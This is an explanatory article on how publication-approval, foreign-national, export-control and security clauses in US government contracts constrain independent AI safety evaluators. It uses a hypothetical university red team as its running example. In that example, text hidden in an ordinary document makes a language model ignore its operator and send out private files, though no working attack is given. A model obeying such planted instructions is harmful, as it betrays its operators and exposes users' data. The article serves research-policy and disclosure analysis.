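# Publication and foreign-national restrictions in government AI contracts, and their effect on independent safety evaluation

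## What do these contract terms restrict, and what does an independent safety evaluator need?

Government agreements to fund AI research or buy AI systems often limit what the people doing the work may say about it and which nationalities may do it. A publication restriction forbids the release of information about the work or requires the government's approval first. A foreign-national restriction excludes people who are not citizens of the contracting country, though some versions exempt permanent residents. Both restrictions are older than modern AI. They matter for AI safety because they can affect independent evaluation, which is testing by people who neither built the system nor answer to its developer or buyer, and who can report what they find. Most of the contracts and disputes are in the United States.

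In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a US defence agency pays a university team of six to red-team a commercial language model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Two of the team are doctoral students from abroad. After three months, one of those students finds that a few lines of text hidden in an ordinary document make the model ignore its operator's instructions and send out private files. The agency is about to start using the model, and hospitals and banks already use it.

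A university team that finds a flaw in an AI model under a government contract can tell the agency. The team would also like to tell the developer, who can fix the flaw, the other customers, who are exposed to it, and other researchers, who could check whether rival models have the same weakness. If someone decides that the finding is sensitive, the student who made it may not be allowed to keep working on it. Much of this depends on the contract the university signed before the flaw was found.

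### The agreements

Under a procurement contract, an agency buys goods or services for its own use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defence supplement, DFARS, supply the standard clauses. A grant supports work of public value, and the agency is mostly uninvolved in carrying it out. The Association of American Universities, in a comment on proposed grant rules (AAU (2026)), says grants exist to fund the best science, not to buy research services cheaply. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a grant, starting with the statute that created the programme, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual award.

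A cooperative agreement is close to a grant, except that agency staff expect to take a substantial part in the work. An other transaction agreement is outside the standard procurement rules, and the parties negotiate its terms case by case, so no clause restricting or protecting a researcher applies by default. Under a cooperative research agreement, a government laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities to a joint project but gives its partner no money, and the two sides agree on who may release the results.

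A university can also be bound by the government's terms without contracting directly with the government, because some clauses, known as flow-down clauses, require the main contractor to include them in its subcontracts.

### Four sources of restriction

A contract is only one of the things that could stop the team from disclosing its findings. Four sources of restriction are easy to confuse because they feel alike to researchers.

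| Source | Who imposes it | What breach can cost | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The agency, with the recipient's signature; or a main contractor, through flow-down | Withheld payment, termination, exclusion from future awards | Negotiation before signing; the contracting officer's approval afterwards |
| Export-control law | Congress by statute; the Commerce and State Departments by regulation | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | An exclusion in the rules, or a licence |
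| Classification | Officials with classification authority, under a presidential order | Loss of clearance and job; prosecution | Declassification, or a formal challenge |
| Informal official request | Any official | Nothing in law; perhaps goodwill, access or the next grant | Declining |

Contract clauses are the most varied of the four. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic* lists an Army Research Laboratory clause that requires approval before foreign persons work on the contract; a FAR clause, "Rights in Data – Special Works", that bars the release of data produced for the government's internal use; and DFARS 252.204-7000, the standard defence clause on disclosing information. A contractor that breaches a clause can lose more than the contract. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing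 Universities* (2026) that every added requirement increases exposure under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government.

Export-control law applies whether or not there is a contract. Even in a US laboratory, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A Commerce Department rule effective 19 November 2026 removed the specific control on the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of the most advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The law can still apply if the team needs other controlled material for a test, such as technical data about a weapon.

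UTEP warns its researchers that the FAR's security clause allows the government to change a project's classification while the work is under way. The team in the example could therefore start an open project and have it classified before they finish. An alternate version of the clause at least lets a university terminate the contract if it cannot comply.

An informal request is a phone call asking the team to delay the paper. The team doesn't have to agree, but the caller's agency may also decide on their next award, and agencies do openly use funding as leverage. In 2026 the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) told certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations and end the problematic ones by 31 August if they wanted to stay eligible for federal research money. That was a formal demand, but a researcher who gets an informal request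 will have heard of it.

### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

By contrast, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985, says that the government should leave the results of "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the directive makes classification the means of imposing it.

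The argument behind it had run for almost a decade. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in the magazine *Physics Today*, traced the argument to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The fear was that the Soviet bloc was gathering American scientific knowledge. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel agreed that much technology had leaked, but concluded that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

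The question was still open in December 1982, when the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered a review to produce a policy for protecting "Sensitive, but Unclassified, Scientific Information". The policy that emerged three years later was more or less the opposite. In between, the presidents of several major research universities argued that classification was the best way to protect any information that needed it, according to a policy document from LSU Health Sciences Center. Their argument still holds, because classification is a serious, visible step that an official has to justify, whereas "sensitive" can cover almost anything. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) cited widespread concern that efforts to stop technology leaks could restrain open scientific exchange.

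The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and "product utilization". Each agency must decide before making an award whether classification is appropriate, and must review its awards periodically. Classification is the only restriction allowed on the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

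The policy against restrictions has two weak points. First, it makes an exception for statutes, which allows restrictions under export-control law. A critic of the time, in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, already saw a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. Second, the policy defines research as fundamental if people ordinarily publish it. If a team signs away its right to publish, its work may no longer count as fundamental, and the policy may no longer cover it.

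The export rules exclude fundamental research only where the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". *Contract Accord 7* (2019), a contract guide from the university-industry body UIDP, lists terms that can forfeit the exclusion, including a sponsor's right to approve publications and a limit on foreign participants. Accepting a publication clause can therefore bring the project under export-control law and raise the question of whether the two foreign students may take part. The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not its inputs, according to the guide. If the developer shares controlled technical data in confidence, the students may need a licence to see it, even if the eventual paper is open to everyone.

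Later administrations kept the directive. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that it would remain in effect "in the interim", pending a review of export controls (Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*). Restrictive clauses still appeared in awards. A task force of two university associations later reported that universities across the country had seen a significant increase over three years in terms limiting publication or foreign nationals (AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*).

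The Defense Department answered with instructions to its staff in 2008, then with firmer ones in *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memorandum by Ashton Carter, then the under secretary in charge of acquisition. Under the memorandum, work funded by a grant or contract counts as fundamental if basic-research money (category 6.1) pays for it, whoever does it, or if applied-research money (category 6.2) pays for it and it takes place on a university campus. Managers should not run such work in ways that lead to restrictions on publication or foreign researchers. Exceptions should be "extremely rare" and need high-level approval. Restrictions on a main contractor must not be passed on to a subcontractor doing fundamental research.

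If the team with the hidden-text flaw is working on campus with applied-research funds, the presumption is that it may publish and that its students may stay on the project. The memorandum makes an exception for applied research likely to disclose performance characteristics of military systems that are "unique and critical to defense". That hardly describes a chatbot that banks also use, but it might well describe a version adapted for choosing targets. The exception also requires that the contract already record the restriction, so the agency cannot invoke it after seeing the result.

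The same work has less protection off campus. A nonprofit testing group or a small company doing identical red-teaming with applied-research money falls outside the definition. So does work funded from later-stage development budgets, where Carter left openness to the discretion of acquisition staff. Testing a product that an agency is about to field looks more like later-stage work than like basic science, and the 1985 text distinguishes "product utilization" from fundamental research. When the directive was written, there was no reason to consider whether red-teaming counts as research at all for these purposes.

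The directive is still in force. According to the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, the Defense Department reaffirmed it in guidance cleared for release in August 2025, which gives programme managers a decision tool for recognising fundamental research (COGR, 2025). Mayer Brown called the directive "still-current" in March 2026. But because it is a presidential directive and not a statute, a later president can withdraw it, and a researcher has no obvious way to sue over a clause that conflicts with it.

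The set of permitted collaborators has changed. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China welcomed a new Pentagon policy that bars fundamental-research awards from supporting collaboration with any entity on a US restricted list (*Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition*, 2026). The National Science Foundation announced a similar ban in July. These bans depend on a collaborator's institution, not nationality, so they treat a Chinese citizen enrolled at an American university differently from a co-author at a listed Chinese university.

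In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending, proposed a wider change that would rewrite the rules for all federal grants. One new section would bar spending grant money on a collaboration with a "covered foreign country or covered foreign entity" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework*, 2026). University associations also warned that disallowing publication and conference costs would limit the spread of findings (COGR, AAU and APLU, *OMB NPRM*, 2026). This would restrict publication less directly, since researchers could still publish, but not with grant money. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026), but more than 100 organisations have complained to Congress that other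 agencies are copying parts of it into their own rules (Inside Higher Ed, *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026).

### What an evaluator needs

To find the flaw and make the finding useful, the team needed four things. The first is access to the system, which can mean anything from typing prompts into the public version to running the model with its safeguards off or examining its weights. The second is information about the system, including what the developer trained it to do, what instructions the agency has given it, and what files and tools it can reach. Without this information, a tester may spend weeks on a harmless oddity and miss a serious fault. The third is skilled people. Few people are good at attacking language models, and they are not all citizens of the same country. The fourth is freedom to report the flaw, including to people outside the agency.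 Telling the agency protects the agency, but the hospitals and banks stay exposed until somebody tells the developer, and outside researchers cannot check the result until somebody publishes it.

Evaluators differ in which of these they lack. A developer's own testers have the most access and information, but they answer to the company that sells the product. Government testers can handle classified material and may have the standing to ask a company for more than it shows the public, but they answer to a government that may also be the customer. Outside evaluators at universities, nonprofits and specialist firms have the best claim to independence but usually the least access. They can also lose that claim by signing a contract. If the buyer of the model is paying the six researchers and can veto their paper, they are no longer independent in the sense that matters here, however honest they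 are.

The restrictions work differently in three settings. Where the government funds the research, the evaluator is a party to the agreement, or to a subcontract under it, and can read and negotiate the terms. Where the government buys the system, the contract is between an agency and a developer, and an outside evaluator may find that nobody is allowed to give them access. Where the government does the testing itself, as the Commerce Department does through its AI testing centre, CAISI (founded as the US AI Safety Institute), access is much less of a problem. It is uncertain, though, whether anyone outside the government and the company will learn the result.

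## How does a publication-approval clause work?

The Defense Department's standard publication restriction, *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars a contractor from releasing "any unclassified information, regardless of medium" about the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. The red team in the opening example therefore could not share such information with the model's developer, the hospitals and banks that use the model, or researchers at other institutions. The restriction also covers most peer reviewers and any thesis examiner who works elsewhere, so the team would need permission before it submits a paper, not just before the paper is published.

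The clause requires the contractor to get permission to release even harmless information. The current instructions, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), tell contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, to use the clause when the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". That test determines only whether the clause goes into the contract, not which information needs approval.

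### Asking for permission

A contractor can release information only if the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information is already in the public domain, or it comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

The public-domain exception would let the team discuss attacks that other people have published. It wouldn't cover an undisclosed flaw in a public chatbot, even if anybody could have found it. Somebody else would have to disclose the flaw first, because the team can't do so without breaching the clause.

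To get approval, the contractor must send the contracting officer a request at least 10 business days before the proposed release date, identifying the specific information, the medium and the purpose of the release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer, so if two weeks pass without a reply, the team still can't publish because it has no written approval. The clause also sets no standard for the decision. The officer doesn't have to find that the information is sensitive, give reasons, or consider whether cutting one paragraph would solve the problem, and the clause provides no appeal.

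The duty to get approval seems to outlast the contract. In a rule notice, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), officials responded to a commenter who asked whom to contact if the contract had ended and the contracting officer could not be reached. They pointed to the office that had awarded the contract, which implies that a contractor still needs permission after the work is over. Officials also deleted proposed exceptions for defence audits, inspector-general investigations and federal subpoenas, because the clause had never protected information from release in those circumstances.

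### Review and refusal

A right to review a draft is different from a power to refuse publication, although either can keep a researcher waiting. *Objectionable Clauses*, a guide from the University of Texas at San Antonio, reproduces an Army Research Laboratory clause that is closer to a right of review. Before publishing, each side must consult the other and give it "ample opportunity" to read the draft, object and file patent applications. The contractor must allow 60 days. The quoted terms do not require the laboratory's consent, but the clause cites Army rules on operations security, so the contractor would find it hard to ignore an objection on those grounds.

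An evaluator should probably prefer the 60 days to the 10 business days, despite the longer wait, because the 60-day wait has a definite end. A team that knows its publication date can agree on a schedule with the developer and have a fix ready.

The Army reviews drafts mainly because an unclassified draft can reveal details that officials have good cause to protect. Review also gives both sides time to file for patents, and the Army says it wants the public to have as much accurate information as possible. The Department of Defense justified requiring approval more broadly, saying that releasing information about defence contracts carries potential security risks, so the contracting officer must be involved. It added that contract research is often applied or advanced work that could produce "the seed for future defense technologies".

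That argument is fair for a new radar but much weaker for a flaw in a chatbot that banks and hospitals already use, because secrecy also leaves those customers exposed. The agency in the example has a decent reason to want a delay, since publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the model would help attackers. But a review of fixed length would address that concern, and the disclosure clause sets no time limit.

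### The fundamental-research determination

The team doesn't need permission to publish if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The officer makes this determination after the agency's contracting office has agreed on the project's scope with the contractor and whoever will do the research.

Under the Department of War procedures, the officer must determine whether a project is fundamental research when the project is added to the statement of work, the part of the contract that describes the job. That can happen before the award or in a later modification that changes the statement of work. The team therefore can't wait until it finds something interesting and then ask the officer to declare that finding fundamental research. At that point, it would ordinarily have to request approval to publish.

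The project must also involve no "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that must be safeguarded or limited in distribution under law, regulation or government-wide policy. Such information is covered if the department supplied it for the contract and marked or identified it, or if the contractor collected, developed, received or used it in support of the work. One type is technical information with a military or space application that is subject to release controls. This type excludes information that is lawfully public without restriction.

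The exclusion follows mostly from the definitions. Researchers ordinarily share the results of fundamental research broadly, and nobody may share covered defense information that way, so the same information can't be both. But the condition applies to the whole project, not only its results. If the agency gives the team a controlled document about how its copy of the model connects to a targeting database, the project involves covered defense information even if the paper never mentions the database. The definition also includes information that the contractor develops, so a project that starts without covered defense information may later involve it. The clause doesn't settle what happens to a determination that the officer has already signed.

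A determination can cover a specified part of the statement of work, as long as the officer records that in the contract. The university could therefore split the work into two tasks, one for testing the public model and one for testing the agency's own set-up, with a determination covering only the first.

The clause is in tension with the 2010 Carter memorandum, which generally treats applied research on a university campus as fundamental. Under the clause, such research counts as fundamental only if a contracting officer has said so in writing. Without that written determination, a university must ask permission even if its work plainly meets the memorandum's definition. One commenter on the draft of the 2013 rule asked the Department of Defense to presume that funded research is fundamental unless it determines otherwise. The department replied that such a presumption might suit grants,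 which the clause doesn't govern, but not contracts.

### The 2013 and 2016 amendments, and the rewrite

The clause dates from 1987, according to UTSA, and a 1991 update made no substantive changes. In June 2011, the department proposed revising it as part of a larger rule on safeguarding unclassified information. Of the 49 respondents to the proposal, 14 commented on the parts that became the separate disclosure rule. That rule took effect on 8 August 2013.

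The 2013 rule added the exception for fundamental research. The department first proposed that the contracting office certify the research, but later required a written determination instead. It also cut the notice period for approval requests from the proposed 45 days to 10 business days, saying communication technology had improved since it first wrote the clause. One commenter asked the department to keep the clause out of university contracts for basic and applied research, except in extremely rare cases. The department replied only that a contracting officer may omit the clause after judging that the information can be freely released.

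An amendment of 21 October 2016, listed in the Department of Defense's *OMB Control No. 0704-0225*, added the condition about covered defense information. Under the 2013 version, a project needed only the written determination to qualify. Since the amendment, one controlled file among a project's inputs has been enough to disqualify it, even if nobody would object to publishing the results.

The disclosure clause has since remained unchanged through a rewrite of the whole procurement rulebook. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes two phases for the defence rules. The department first issues class deviations, which are instructions that replace the codified text for its contracting officers, and then makes permanent rules after public comment. The July 2026 deviation keeps the clause's number, terms and October 2016 date.

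The instruction on when to use the clause has moved. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4* (2026) removed it from DFARS 204.404-70(a), effective 17 February. It is now at 240.372-3(a), under a heading about safeguarding classified information, even though the clause covers only unclassified information. The codified clause still cites the old number, so a university that copies its negotiating letter from an older template will probably cite the wrong paragraph.

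### Civilian agencies

By default, universities have much more freedom to publish under contracts with civilian agencies. The rewritten *Part 27* of the *FAR Overhaul* bars agencies from limiting how universities and colleges carry out unclassified basic or applied research, or what they report about their results, unless a statute allows it. The codified version, *27.404-4 Contractor's release, publication, and use of data*, has the same effect in slightly different wording. If a civilian agency had hired the six researchers to do applied research, they could have published the flaw without asking for approval.

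The rule has gaps. It doesn't apply to the Defense Department, which has its own data rules. It doesn't protect companies or nonprofit testing groups. An agency may restrict them as far as its own supplement to the FAR allows, if it writes the restriction into the contract. The rule also lets agencies control the release of software that is, or is meant to be, "developed to the point of practical application". A red team's most useful product may well be a program that generates thousands of hidden-text attacks, and the agency could block the program's release even though it would have to allow the team to publish its paper.

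A test set is harder to classify. *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014), the standard civilian data clause, excludes databases from its definition of software, so the software rule should not cover a file of attack prompts. But the clause also defines software to include programs whose instructions "allow or cause a computer to perform a specific operation", and a prompt that makes a model send out private files does something quite similar. Nobody had prompts in mind in 2014, and the argument seems strained, but an agency that wanted to withhold a test set could try it.

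FAR 52.227-14 also has copyright rules, which are easy to mistake for publication rules. They affect who controls copying of the test set, but not whether the team may show it to anyone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a contractor may assert copyright in journal articles based on its data without approval, but needs written permission to assert it in other data. A variant called Alternate IV gives that permission in advance. Agencies use it for most basic and applied research that universities carry out alone, except where one purpose is to develop software for the government to distribute to the public. Under *3027.409 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses*, Homeland Security includes Alternate IV wherever it uses the basic clause, unless a senior contracting official approves an exclusion.

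FAR 52.227-17, "Rights in Data – Special Works", is the civilian clause that works most like the defence one. In the version that UTSA quotes, the contractor may not "use, release, reproduce, distribute, or publish" the data it produces without the contracting officer's written permission. This is stricter than the defence clause in one respect, because the defence clause would let the team use its test set on another model in its own laboratory.

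Agencies use the special-works clause mainly when they buy data for their own internal use. The examples in the *FAR Overhaul* text include investigatory reports and collections of data whose early release could prejudice a later purchase or an enforcement action. The government restricts publication to prevent such harm, which is sensible, since an agency choosing between two suppliers wouldn't want its scoring notes published. The data-collection example excludes data from research, development or experimental work.

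Whether an agency can restrict publication depends largely on how it describes the job. If the contract is for "applied research on vulnerabilities in language models", a civilian agency can't stop the university from reporting its results. If it is for "a report to inform the purchase of a document assistant", the contract may include the special-works clause, even if the same six people run the same tests. UTSA advises removing the clause from contracts for basic or applied research. As a compromise, the contract may set conditions and time limits for the contractor's own release of the data.

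The Department of Homeland Security's *Subpart 3035.70—Information Dissemination by Educational Institutions* favours wide dissemination of "non-sensitive" research and lets universities publish it. For sensitive or classified research, the contracting officer must add a term requiring a designated official to approve dissemination. The subpart doesn't define "sensitive". This seems to conflict with the FAR rule, because research can be sensitive but unclassified, and the FAR allows agencies to restrict unclassified university research only where a statute provides for it. A university in that position should ask which statute the agency is relying on.

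The rewrite also kept these civilian clauses. The new Part 27 still specifies when agencies should use 52.227-14 and 52.227-17, and the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS RFO Deviation Part 27* does not list either among the deleted clauses. The FAR Council, which writes the government-wide rules, is now making the temporary texts permanent in stages, so the wording could still change.

### The same flaw under two contracts

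Suppose first that the university contracts directly with the defence agency and holds a determination covering its tests of the commercial model. The determination doesn't cover a separate task, which is to test the agency's own set-up. When the student finds the hidden-text flaw in the commercial model, the team can call the developer that afternoon, warn the hospitals, submit the paper, and post the test set and the attack program, because all of these came out of the project that the determination covers. Unlike the civilian rule, the disclosure clause treats code and findings alike.

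The team would still need approval to reveal that the flaw also works on the agency's copy, or to describe the files that copy can access. It should also be careful about accepting material from the agency. If a programme manager emails a controlled document to the people working on the open project, the agency could argue that the project now involves covered defense information.

Now suppose a software company holds the contract to build a document assistant for the agency on the same commercial model, and it hires the university to attack the assistant. Nobody has asked for a determination. The clause requires the company to put "a similar requirement" into every subcontract, including the duty to pass it on to any further subcontractors. The university therefore accepts the ban when it signs its subcontract.

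The company's version may be stricter than the original. The University of Rochester's *Export Controls Information* gives an example of wording that has no exceptions and forbids all "dissemination or publication" of information developed under the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. It warns researchers that such terms can also appear in a request for proposals or a sponsor's cover letter.

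When the student finds the flaw, the team can report it to the company paying for the tests. To tell the developer, the team has to give the company a written request, which the company passes to the contracting officer. Several commenters on the draft of the 2013 rule objected to giving the main contractor a role in deciding whether a subcontractor's work was fundamental research. The Department of Defense answered that subcontractors shouldn't bypass the main contractor, because they have no contract with the government. The clause sets no deadline for the company to forward a request or for the officer to answer it, and the company may be reluctant to publicise a flaw in its own product.

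An approval covers only the information, medium and purpose named in the request. An evaluator with permission to warn the developer needs separate approval to publish a paper, and again to release the test set behind it.

| What the team wants to release | University contracts directly, with a determination | University is a subcontractor, with no determination |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw, to the developer | Free to release | Company can delay the request; officer can refuse it or not answer |
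| The flaw, in a paper | Free to release | The same, and the team must ask before submitting to outside reviewers |
| The test set | Free to release | Held back unless the request names it |
| The attack program | Free to release | Held back unless the request names it |
| Results on the agency's own system | Officer can refuse or not answer | Company can delay the request; officer can refuse it or not answer |

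The university, as subcontractor, could have avoided most of this by persuading the company to ask for a determination before the red-teaming went into the statement of work. In 2013 the Department of Defense confirmed that its contracting offices may work with both the main contractor and the research performer on a determination, and that a determination carries down to the parts of a subcontract that it covers. If the company has to modify the statement of work to bring the university in partway through, the time to ask is when it makes that change.

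Without a determination, the university may also lose the export-control exclusion for fundamental research, in which case the two foreign students might not be allowed on the team.

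## How do security and export rules decide which nationalities may work on a contract?

A foreign student may still be able to work on a project that has lost the fundamental-research exclusion. The university has to work out whether the project uses or produces controlled information and, if so, whether it needs a licence before the student can see it. The contract may also have its own nationality rules, which are sometimes stricter than export law.

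### Deemed exports

Two sets of regulations cover deemed exports. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with military uses, plus some less sensitive military items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms and related technical data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, defines a deemed export in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* as the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Instructions for making a controlled laser would count, but a finding that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not, and information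 outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, so a foreign researcher may be allowed to run a program without being allowed to read its source code.

A conversation, an email or a look at a screen counts as a release if it reveals the technology. Sharing a password also needs authorisation if the person sharing it knows that this will lead to an unauthorised release.

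Permanent residents are usually exempt from export restrictions because the regulations don't count them as foreign. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) includes lawful permanent residents in the arms rules' definition of a "U.S. person". The matching definition in the eCFR's *Foreign person* also excludes "protected individuals", such as refugees and people with asylum. That category comes from a statute against hiring discrimination. A university that turns away a green-card holder "because of export controls" has misread the rules. It may also be breaking that statute, unless a law or a government contract requires citizenship.

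For everyone else, the rules depend on the person's country, which the EAR and the ITAR determine differently. The EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. A British researcher who used to be an Iranian citizen is British under the EAR, but under the ITAR, sharing technical data with her is an export to both Britain and Iran.

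Even a release of technology to a foreign person often needs no licence. The need for one depends on whether the item is on Commerce's control list, why it is listed, and which country the person comes from. Unlisted items fall into a residual category called EAR99, which needs a licence only for certain destinations, users and uses. Under the EAR, officials have 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, and that period can be paused while they wait for information. A student who had to wait 90 days would miss an entire three-month red-teaming project.

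### How a clause can forfeit the exclusion

To keep the exclusion, researchers must intend to publish their results and be free to do so. A sponsor may still check a draft for the sponsor's own proprietary information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts publication vetoes, limits on foreign participants, and limits on showing drafts to non-citizens as national security controls, but not a general reminder to obey export law. DFARS 252.225-7048 essentially tells contractors to comply with export law, so it shouldn't end a project's exclusion, although UIDP lists it among the clauses that might. A university that finds the clause in a draft contract should still ask why it is there, because someone may expect the project to involve controlled material.

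The loss can be temporary, because the results qualify again once every restriction has expired or the government has removed it. The paper can then be published, but this doesn't help a student who needed to see the work while it was going on.

The rules are less clear when a sponsor has to approve each foreign team member and does so. The approval satisfies the contract, but export controls may still apply. Under the EAR, government-funded research with such controls still qualifies as fundamental research if the researchers have satisfied all of them and are free to publish, so the university could argue that the exclusion still applies. But the definition of fundamental research also requires that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions" for national security reasons, and these researchers have accepted the approval requirement. A cautious export office would probably check the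 control list anyway.

Safety evaluators can also lose the exclusion through their own choices, even if no sponsor restricts publication. They often publish a finding but withhold the working attack so that nobody can copy it. Under the EAR, once researchers or their institution decide to restrict part of their results, that part becomes subject to the regulations. If the attack is also on the control list, the university may need a licence before showing it to a foreign colleague who joins the team later. Publishing the attack would avoid the licence, which creates a perverse incentive to release it. Voluntary government review carries less risk of losing the exclusion, because research released in line with the review still counts as intended for publication.

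The arms rules' exclusion for fundamental research covers only work at accredited American institutions of higher learning, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, whereas the EAR's exclusion can also cover research done elsewhere. An independent testing nonprofit can therefore use the EAR exclusion but not the one in the arms rules, even if it does the same work as a university.

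### Clauses that require approval of each person

Some contracts require the sponsor to approve foreign team members one by one. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Selected Troublesome/Unacceptable Clauses Related to Information Release and Foreign Nationals* collects examples. Many of these clauses are old, and agencies have replaced some, but they show how much the terms vary.

The Army Corps of Engineers' version requires its headquarters to approve every foreign national, including subcontractors' employees, before they start work. The contractor must send a description of each person's tasks, proof of immigration status and a background questionnaire. In an alternate form, the agency amends the contract to name each approved person and their nationality. The Army Research Laboratory asks for documents at least two weeks ahead, but on unclassified "public domain" contracts it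 lets a local official approve foreign nationals for the full length of the contract. The National Security Agency has bidders declare any non-citizens and warns that it may bar them from all or part of the work.

The definitions also vary. An Air Force clause from 1997 exempts permanent residents but requires approval for anyone, "regardless of nationality or citizenship", who works for a foreign-owned firm, so an American employee of a British testing company would need approval. A small-business subcontract in the same collection requires both the contracting officer and the director of an intelligence and security office to approve all non-citizens, expressly including permanent residents.

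None of these clauses sets a deadline for the sponsor to answer. If a team realizes halfway through a project that it needs a specialist in attacks hidden in images, and the best one available is Canadian, it may not be able to bring her in before the project ends.

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the government-wide category that includes the "covered defense information" in the disclosure clause. Access to CUI requires a lawful government purpose, and there is no general nationality rule. Nationality can still limit access in two ways. Export-controlled information is one category of CUI, as UIDP notes, so the licensing rules apply to it. An agency can also mark a document NOFORN ("no foreign dissemination"), which bars all non-citizens, including permanent residents, from seeing it.

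Computer security is the bigger burden for most evaluators. DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a defence contractor to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) under NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 requirements, such as multi-factor login and detailed access logs. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and any outside cloud service that holds the information must meet a government security baseline. These rules are awkward for red teams, which ordinarily feed documents to a commercial model and see what leaks. Putting a CUI document into a public chatbot would break the rules.

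The Defense Department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors that handle CUI generally need Level 2, either by assessing themselves or by hiring an accredited assessor. The department's 2024 rule creating the scheme estimated what a three-year cycle costs:

| Level 2 route | Small organisation | Larger organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
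| Outside certification | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the ground that contractors already had to meet them. For a five-person nonprofit, outside certification alone would cost about $21,000 per person. A large university can spread the cost over many contracts, but a small evaluator might have only one. Under the phase-in schedule from 2025, the department would start requiring outside certification for applicable CUI contracts on 10 November 2026.

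### Classified contracts

The FAR's security clause, 52.204-2 in the codified text, applies when a contractor needs access to classified information. The contractor must then have a facility clearance, which requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Its senior managers need clearances too.

Officials also look for foreign ownership, control or influence by asking about foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If they find enough, they may require safeguards, such as putting cleared American citizens on the board. If an evaluation nonprofit turns down money from AI developers to stay independent and takes it from a foreign foundation instead, the foreign money may count against it.

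Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with rare skills a limited access authorisation, up to the Secret level, if no suitable citizen is available. Permanent residents also need this authorisation, even though export law treats them like citizens.

### What the rules control in AI

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to control model weights specifically. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and required a licence to export their weights to any country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. The Commerce Department believed at the time that no existing model met the test.

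The control never had any practical effect, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Lawyers still had to deal with the rule because it remained legally in effect, as GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed a year later in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't formally repeal it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

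The replacement controls chips but adds no new control on model weights. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Holland & Knight give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it doesn't affect a Chinese student at an American university.

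Commerce can still have jurisdiction over unpublished weights under the EAR. But now that the specific control is gone, a university will usually not need a licence to let a foreign team member examine them, unless another rule covers that person, use or model.

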